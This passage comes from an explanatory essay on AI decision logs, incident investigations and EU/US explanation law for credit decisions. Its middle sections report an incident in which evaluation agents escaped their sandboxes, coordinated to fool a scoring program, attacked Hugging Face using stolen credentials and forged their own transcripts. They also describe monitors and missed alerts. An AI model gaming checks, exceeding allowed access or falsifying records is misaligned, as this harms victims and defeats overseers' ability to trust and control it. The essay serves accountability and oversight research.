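Investigators had to look beyond the log for some of the reasons. The log contained the one-second delay, but it was Uber that explained it had added the delay because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres. The timeline gives the labels "vehicle" and "other" but doesn't show what in the sensor data led to them. The NTSB attributed the software's failure to classify the woman as a pedestrian to its design, which did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Investigators also could not tell whether the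 car had begun its planned slowdown before the operator took the wheel, because of a slight communication delay.

### What a single network would have recorded

Some developers instead train an end-to-end network to turn camera images directly into steering and braking. If such a car had hit the woman, its log might contain the video, the commands and every number the network calculated in between. But none of those numbers would have a label such as "bicycle" or "standing still".

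Investigators would know that the car had not braked, but not whether the network had missed the woman, misjudged her path, or predicted the collision and failed to respond. Each failure would need a different repair. To find out which had occurred, they would have to rerun the network on altered video or trace its internal features, which would again mean inferring an explanation from outside.

A log of intermediate values can explain a decision if people understand what the values mean and the system uses them to decide. Uber's labels were informative because the next stage of the software used them to predict the woman's path. A developer could train the network to output labels as well, but they would explain its driving only if the driving depended on them. Written reasoning is often understandable even though the system didn't use it to decide.

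### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately in sandboxes, closed environments without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

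Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack but did not know which model was responsible when it announced the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Its records showed what the intruder had done on its systems, but investigators needed OpenAI's records to learn whose agents were responsible and what the attack was for.

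An agent that wants the answers to a test might search the same files as one that wants to know how the test is marked. The motive of the agents that searched Hugging Face's datasets may therefore be less clear than it first seemed, when Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers that would let them pass the test.

OpenAI then invited two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to spend six days at its offices. The three had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and full written reasoning. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents' main aim was to understand the program that scored the test.

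The agents' messages were consistent with their reasoning. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way, and many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had such tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained flags. They shared ideas for fooling it, assigned each other work, and turned to Hugging Face, hoping that records of other test runs would show how the scoring worked. Since they could already produce the flags, they had more reason to find out how to get them accepted than to steal answers.

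The messages between agents are stronger evidence of motive than one agent's account of itself. Wijk and colleagues could trace a message from the agent that wrote it to the agents that read it, and see what those readers did next. The agents also wrote openly about cheating, which they are unlikely to have invented to make themselves look good.

The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program checked how an agent got its flag. OpenAI had not set it up to do that. Without the agents' written words, an investigator who knew this would have had little reason to suspect that they were trying to get past such a check.

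The obvious test of this explanation would be to tell new agents that nobody checks their transcripts and see whether they leave Hugging Face alone. But Wijk and colleagues could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

Wijk and colleagues also do not know why a large number of agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why these agents followed each other's instructions. The investigation's agreed scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

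### Missing and false entries

An investigator can draw the wrong conclusion from a readable log if entries are missing. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Most transcripts had small gaps, partly because resets of the agents' environments had erased recent activity. Some agents had also communicated outside the message board. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

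Some entries were also false. The agents aimed to hide their cheating from the scoring program, and one considered planting a "sanitized fake trajectory" for it to find. Several agents learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were obvious, small-scale tests, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

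A hash chain would not have exposed these entries, because they were already false when they entered the log. Winfield and colleagues designed their flight recorder to protect the robot from the recorder. If agents can hack, developers also need to protect the recorder from them, for example by logging commands on a separate machine that the agents cannot reach.

The agents did not seem interested in falsifying their written reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scoring program would not look at it. Wijk and colleagues suggest, though they are unsure, that the agents may have learned this because OpenAI tries not to train models on their reasoning. If so, a developer that started grading the reasoning might give agents a motive to falsify the part of the record that best reveals their aims.

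### Who controls the evidence

The company that built a system usually holds the records of its failures. Uber gave the NTSB the data on its software and, on request, a playback of the sensor readings. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists three members of the group that examined the software: an NTSB investigator, Uber's chief of staff for self-driving, and a director from Volvo, which made the car. The NTSB compared Uber's data with records from Volvo's equipment and found the data on the car's motion consistent.

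The NTSB could not use Volvo's equipment to confirm how Uber's software had classified the woman. Uber had little reason to invent a record that made its software look so bad, but the NTSB still depended on the company it was investigating for the most important part of the timeline.

Wijk and colleagues depended on OpenAI even more. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, supplied the data, and could remove any non-public information from their report. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. It first gave them about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, it provided 1,196 from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set.

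Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting and editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future. Investigators who did not need an invitation would have less reason to worry about this.

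METR wants outside experts to have much broader access after serious incidents, including the ability to run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. With that access, the experts could test an explanation instead of only looking for support in the records.

### Records that nobody has time to read

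Many of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were millions of tokens long. Three people could not read them in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysing agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One summary did not make it clear that an agent was being deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They checked what they could by hand, but had to rely on the summaries for much of the rest.

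Hugging Face had a different problem when it used AI to read its logs. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the safeguards of commercial models could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, so the company had to run an open model, GLM 5.2, on its own computers.

Reading a record in time to intervene is harder still. OpenAI, in its technical report on the incident, describes several warnings before the attack:

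- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and discovered the message board, but the on-call team advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator control of an internal system. They took it offline, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

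The leaders responsible for incident response did not realise what the message board was or why it mattered. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. The records were good enough to reconstruct the events in August, but they had not led anyone to prevent the attack.

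### Whether other safeguards would have worked

In its technical report, OpenAI claims that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The agents had run without the cyber safeguards and automatic review the company applies to its released models. They first reached the internet on 8 July, so an alert that day would have given staff more than two days to stop them before they got into Hugging Face's servers.

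OpenAI reached this conclusion about its own guardrails after the event, when it already knew what the attack looked like. An outsider judging the claim would need to know how often the guardrails raise false alarms on ordinary work, and whether they would catch an attack that OpenAI had not studied. To stop an attack, staff would also have to act on the alert, which they had failed to do in June. The claim is some evidence that monitoring could have detected the attack in time, but weak evidence that OpenAI would have stopped it.

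Uber made a similar claim after the crash in Tempe. It told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). By then Uber had changed the software to keep an object's past positions when reclassifying it. This was a sensible repair for the fault recorded in the log, but software revised after a crash can be expected to handle that particular crash better.

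Volvo simulated what the car's factory-fitted emergency braking would have done if Uber's system had not switched it off, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before hitting her in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But the NTSB published the assumptions and the result for the whole range of variations, so readers can judge the simulation more easily than a bare claim that a safeguard would have worked.

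### Why future records may explain less

Two months before the attack on Hugging Face, the UK AI Security Institute warned in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) that incidents might become harder to investigate. The report draws on a review of the research and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and non-profit organisations. It concludes that overseers currently rely on properties of AI systems that are likely to weaken unless developers act to preserve them. This forecast rests largely on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed about some of the causes, including whether developers will adopt models that reason without writing their reasoning down.

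Taylor's summary of the report, posted on the forum LessWrong, lists more specific risks. One is that AI systems, which now store memories and communicate with each other in text, might in future store memories as lists of numbers that people cannot read. If OpenAI's agents had exchanged such numbers instead of messages, investigators could have saved every one and still not known that the agents were worried about the scoring program.

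Records of actions would remain, and Taylor describes them as a minimum level of oversight for tasks where harmful actions are obviously incriminating. A break-in at Hugging Face is such an action, but a loan refused for a bad reason looks like any other refusal in a log of actions. Methods for examining a model's internal calculation might help, but according to the report they are not mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

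Future models might also keep changing their parameters between uses. A version number alone would then no longer identify the model our lender used when it refused the applicant. To replay the decision, the lender would need a copy of the parameters from that moment, which it would have to save before knowing whether anyone would complain.

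## What the law asks of high-stakes decisions, and whether logs supply it

Suppose our lender operates in the European Union. A regulator will want to know whether the model works properly across thousands of applications, the lender's staff need to know how far to rely on a score of 0.90, and our applicant wants to know why the lender refused. Different rules address these needs, and only some of those rules apply in late 2026.

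| Rule | Who receives the information | Does it apply to lenders yet? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 13, 19 and 26: logs and instructions | Regulators, developers, and companies that use the system | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86: right to an explanation | The applicant | Probably since 2 August 2026 |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15: "meaningful information" about automated decisions | The applicant | Since 2018 |
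| US Regulation B: specific reasons for refusing credit | The applicant | Yes, for lenders in the US |

The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready. According to the law firm Cooley, the European Commission responded in November 2025 by proposing to change the Act so that the duties would start only after it had confirmed that standards were available. The Council and the European Parliament insisted on fixed dates instead (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), so the duties will start even if the standards are late.

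The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. High-risk AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028 to comply.

### Logs for regulators and companies

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system has become dangerous or has changed substantially. They must also help the system's developer (the "provider" in the Act) and the company using it (the "deployer") monitor how it works in practice. A lender that builds its own model is both provider and deployer.

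These purposes all concern how a system behaves over time. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging individual predictions. The log can reveal which inputs make a system malfunction, as well as any drift, a gradual change in the data the system receives. For example, our lender's data supplier might start counting late phone bills as defaults. Each refusal would look normal, but the log might show the share of applicants with a "recent default" rising from 10% to 25% in a month.

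The guide lists other records needed to trace a fault to its origin, including which data the developer used and how it trained the model. A run log contains neither. If the jump to 0.90 came from a few odd cases among the lender's past loans, the regulator would need the training records to find out. So a record of each run is only part of the evidence, even for the regulator, who benefits most from logging.

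Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a police database. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't specify what a log of credit decisions must contain.

Even this list omits the model's version and how close the match was. It also covers the input only when there was a match, so an investigator asking why the system missed a suspect might have no image to examine, although someone the police wrongly stopped could find out which image caused the mistake. A lender could therefore comply with Article 12 and still lack some of the records needed to replay our applicant's refusal.

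Software logs may also miss problems between the software and its users. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI systems work together, recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough to comply, because many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible or from poor human oversight. Suppose the second lender's agent recommends refusal and an officer clicks "approve recommendation" four seconds later. An ordinary log would contain the click but might not show whether the officer had opened the credit record or knew they were supposed to check it. This is a good reason to record more than the click, but Article 12 doesn't mention such details, and regulators and courts would have to decide whether it requires them. Recording what staff look at, and for how long, also means monitoring them closely, which lenders would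 have to justify under privacy and employment law.

### Keeping logs and understanding them

Articles 19 and 26 of the Act's 2024 text require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Banks keep these logs with the other documents that financial regulation requires. Six months could be too short for our applicant, who contests the refusal about six months later. US lenders generally have to keep a consumer's application and the information they used to evaluate it for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision.

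Neither period helps much if the lender deletes the model. Article 12 covers the recording of events, which don't include a model's parameters. A lender that wants to be able to replay its decisions should therefore keep each version of the model at least as long as the logs that refer to it.

Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions describing the system's accuracy, its limitations and the human oversight it needs. Where relevant, the instructions must also cover any features that help explain the output and describe how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

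If our lender had bought its model, its staff could learn very little from a log entry of "0.90" alone. They would need the instructions to know that 0.90 is a refusal score and not, for instance, a 90% probability of default. The instructions might also state that the model is less accurate for people with short credit histories. Running the model doesn't produce any of this information. Article 13 does not require a reason for each decision, though, so a lender should check before buying a model that it will be able to explain refusals to its applicants.

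### Standards and further powers

A harmonised standard would specify more precisely what lenders should log, and companies that follow one are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had a draft standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC were drafting one that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. A draft can guide engineers, but following it doesn't give companies the legal presumption.

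The final text of the amendment, published by the Council of the EU (2026), requires the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and product-safety law. The Commission must also publish guidance, with a template, on how to monitor AI systems after their release. The deadline for this guidance is 2 September 2027. If the Commission publishes it on that date, lenders will have only three months to adapt their records before the duties start.

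For some AI systems, regulators will be able to demand more than logs. The amendment makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for most systems in which one company developed both the application and the general-purpose model it runs on. The office can order such a company to give it access to the system, explain the system, and keep any data or documents needed for an assessment. Inspectors can question staff about the records they find. A company that refuses to submit to an investigation can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide turnover.

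The second lender's agent might fall under these powers if the lender had bought it from the company that built the language model. The AI Office would then supervise that company, while national authorities would supervise the lender. Our first lender's four-row table doesn't use a general-purpose model, so national authorities alone would supervise it. An order to keep data cannot bring back what a company has already deleted, so these powers only supplement good logging.

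### The refusal of a €10 phone contract

In the data-protection case closest to our applicant's, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, but the firm argued that it could keep this secret to protect its business. It had told the customer, whom the courts call CK, only that it weighted certain social and demographic data equally.

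An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. CK still received nothing more, because the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, thought the firm had already told her enough. When she challenged this, a Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the firm ought to disclose. The expert's list was long:

- the personal data that Dun & Bradstreet had used
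- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value
- other scores calculated under the same rule over a year, so that CK could check that the information was accurate

The Vienna court thought nobody could verify the firm's account without this information. It had good reason to doubt that account, because the information CK received suggested a very good credit standing, yet she had been assessed as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the EU what the law required.

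In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU settled a dispute by finding that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". Scholars had disagreed about this since 2016 because the regulation mentions an explanation only in its introductory recitals, which are not binding. The binding articles refer only to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

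The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step in the decision is enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

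The court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, similar to those Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The court left the Vienna court to decide whether this would be enough in CK's case, so lenders cannot assume that one counterfactual will always satisfy the law.

### What the ruling means for our applicant

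A complete run log sent to the applicant would probably fail the court's test because it would be a detailed description of the steps. For the second lender's agent, it could run to hundreds of pages. The first lender's table might pass because it has only four rows, and most applicants could understand it with a little help. The court objected to complex formulas, so a table for thirty facts would fail.

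The court's suggestion would work well here. The lender could tell our applicant that it would have accepted them without the default or without the low income. It would learn this from the table or a rerun, not from the log. With a more complicated model, the applicant would also need to know what the counterfactual guarantees, since they may learn little from one found by a search about cases even slightly different from it.

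But the lender still needs the log to identify which version and data to use, because it must explain what it actually applied.

A log would also have helped to resolve CK's case. It should have shown the result that Dun & Bradstreet sent to the phone company, which CK could have compared with the favourable account she received. The court said that Dun & Bradstreet had to give her access to the actual credit profile if it had withheld it, and explain any difference between that profile and the account. The log could establish that they differed, but the firm would still have to explain why.

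The applicant can also check the underlying data. The court pointed out that this falls under a separate right of access to one's personal data, not the right to an explanation. The logged copy of the credit record gives the applicant the data they need to check. If it contains someone else's date of birth, they can ask the lender to correct it and then reconsider the decision.

Checking whether the explanation is true is harder. The expert had proposed letting CK see other people's scores, but the court did not give CK a right to see them. If the necessary information contains other people's data or trade secrets, the company must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. Our lender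 would therefore have to let an official examine the model even if the applicant could not. Hash chains and replay could then help the official check that the lender had supplied the right record and the right model.

### When a loan officer takes part

This GDPR right generally covers decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. A lender might try to avoid it by having an officer sign every refusal. According to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA limits a similar workaround. The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract.

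The log of human interventions is therefore important evidence of whether officers made the decisions, but an entry reading "reviewed by an officer" is not enough to show that they did. If officers changed none of the last 10,000 recommendations and spent four seconds on each, the lender would struggle to claim that they were making the decisions. The claim would be much stronger if they often asked for more documents and overruled a tenth of the scores.

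Article 86 of the EU AI Act is wider in this respect, because it covers decisions that a company bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person is then entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so it matters most to our applicant if an officer genuinely made the decision.

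A good log can show the part the system played. For instance, it might show that the model returned a score of 0.90 before the officer opened the file, and that the officer then read the credit record and agreed. But it may not show the main elements of the decision. These include the officer's own reasons, which appear in a log only if the officer wrote them down, and what drove the model's score, which for most models requires a separate explanation. Günther and colleagues doubted that current post-hoc methods were suitable for this purpose.

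### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The published guide to Article 86 gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says that the amendment kept that date as the Act's general starting date and postponed only particular obligations. The postponed rules for high-risk systems are in the first three sections of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On this reading, our applicant has had the Article 86 right since August.

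A lender could object that the section defining which systems count as high-risk is among those postponed. If it does not apply until December 2027, then arguably no system is legally "high-risk" yet, so Article 86 covers none. But Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", and that list already includes credit assessment. This counterargument seems slightly stronger, because the legislators could have postponed Article 86 and did not, but the objection is serious enough that a lender might take it to court.

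People may also not know that they have a right to an explanation. Article 26 will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists this duty as having a grace period. The GDPR already requires lenders to disclose fully automated decisions. But until December 2027, an applicant whose case went to a loan officer might have a right to an explanation without being told that an AI system was involved.

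The GDPR still applies, whatever a court decides about Article 86. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that EU data-protection law continues to cover personal data used under the Act. A lender whose software makes decisions without human involvement therefore cannot use the delay to the AI Act to put off explaining refusals.

### Specific reasons in the United States

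The US has long required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or did not reach the required score. The main line in our lender's log records only a score of 0.90 against a threshold of 0.50, so it would not be an adequate statement of reasons under the regulation.

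According to the official interpretation, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. Our lender could comply by writing "recent default; insufficient income". The applicant would know which facts to check, but not that changing either one would have led to acceptance. The US rule therefore requires less than the counterfactual that the European court suggested, though it is easier to apply to millions of refusals.

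A lender that uses thirty facts has to choose which few to name. Under the official interpretation, it can name those on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who had only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. Either method is simple with a scorecard, where each fact has its own points. A neural network has no such points, so the lender needs a method such as SHAP to estimate how much each fact contributed to the score.

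The choice of comparison group can then change which fact ranks first, as it did with our applicant's SHAP shares. This doesn't affect our applicant, because the lender can name both facts. For someone with thirty facts on file, it could determine whether the mistaken entry appears among the four reasons they are given. A log of the run would not show which comparison group is right. But if the lender also recorded the method and the comparison group, an examiner could see how it chose the reasons and whether it used the same approach for everyone.

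In a 2022 circular, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders may not use an algorithm if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A 2023 circular added that lenders cannot pick the nearest reason from a sample form if it doesn't reflect what counted against the applicant. Such guidance can change quickly, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once in May 2025. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it binds lenders whatever the status of the two circulars.

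This duty is particularly awkward for the second lender, whose language-model agent writes a fluent reason for every refusal. The lender could copy that reason from the log into the letter, but if a stray note in the file had caused the refusal and the agent did not mention it, the letter would give the wrong reason. The lender should at least rerun a sample of cases with each stated factor removed, and investigate if the recommendations rarely change.

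Some laws require something closer to a log. When a French public body uses an algorithm in a decision about someone, the Digital Republic Act of 2016 entitles that person to learn, on request, what data the body processed and where the data came from, how much the algorithm contributed, what weights it applied to their case, and what operations it carried out. For our four-row table or a short scoring card, a well-kept record of the model and the run would contain nearly all of this. For a neural network, a record of the operations could fill thousands of pages without helping the person understand the decision.

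### Holding someone accountable for a system nobody can monitor

Legal responsibility often depends on why someone acted as well as what they did. A lender may refuse a loan because of a default but not because of the applicant's ethnic origin, yet the log of actions would be the same in both cases. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that advances in what AI can do must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it.

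They begin with the attacks and escapes of 2026 and call the attack on Hugging Face a "conspiracy". Their other examples include Anthropic agents that submitted a false tip to a real police department and a Google Gemini model that broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

When people are on trial, conspiracy requires an agreement, and making a false report to the police usually requires knowing that it is false. The messages between OpenAI's agents were good evidence that they had worked together towards a shared aim, but only because people could read them. A log of actions would show the tip to the police, but not whether the agent was trying to deceive them or had mistaken an exercise for a real crime.

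In practice, courts usually consider what the company knew and could have prevented, because they do not put AI systems on trial. Ordinary records can show much of this. OpenAI's alerts in June, and what its staff did about them, are evidence about the company even if nobody understands the agents' motives. The motives still matter for judging what the company should have foreseen and whether a proposed repair would work.

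One possible reply to O'Keefe and Winter is that the law can make a company pay for harm without anyone knowing why its system caused it. Manufacturers can already owe compensation for a defective product even if nobody proves they were careless. This reply works fairly well for a break-in, where the harm is obvious and the victim knows about it, but badly for our applicant, because a wrongful refusal looks the same as a proper one until somebody finds out what caused it.

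Another approach is to hold the company responsible when it cannot explain a decision. Credit law already does this to some extent. A US lender that cannot give specific reasons for refusing credit breaks the law even if the refusal was fair, and the European court allows no exception for complicated systems. Both rules give lenders a practical reason to avoid models they cannot explain. The companies whose agents broke into other people's computers have no equivalent duty to tell each victim the reason for the attack.
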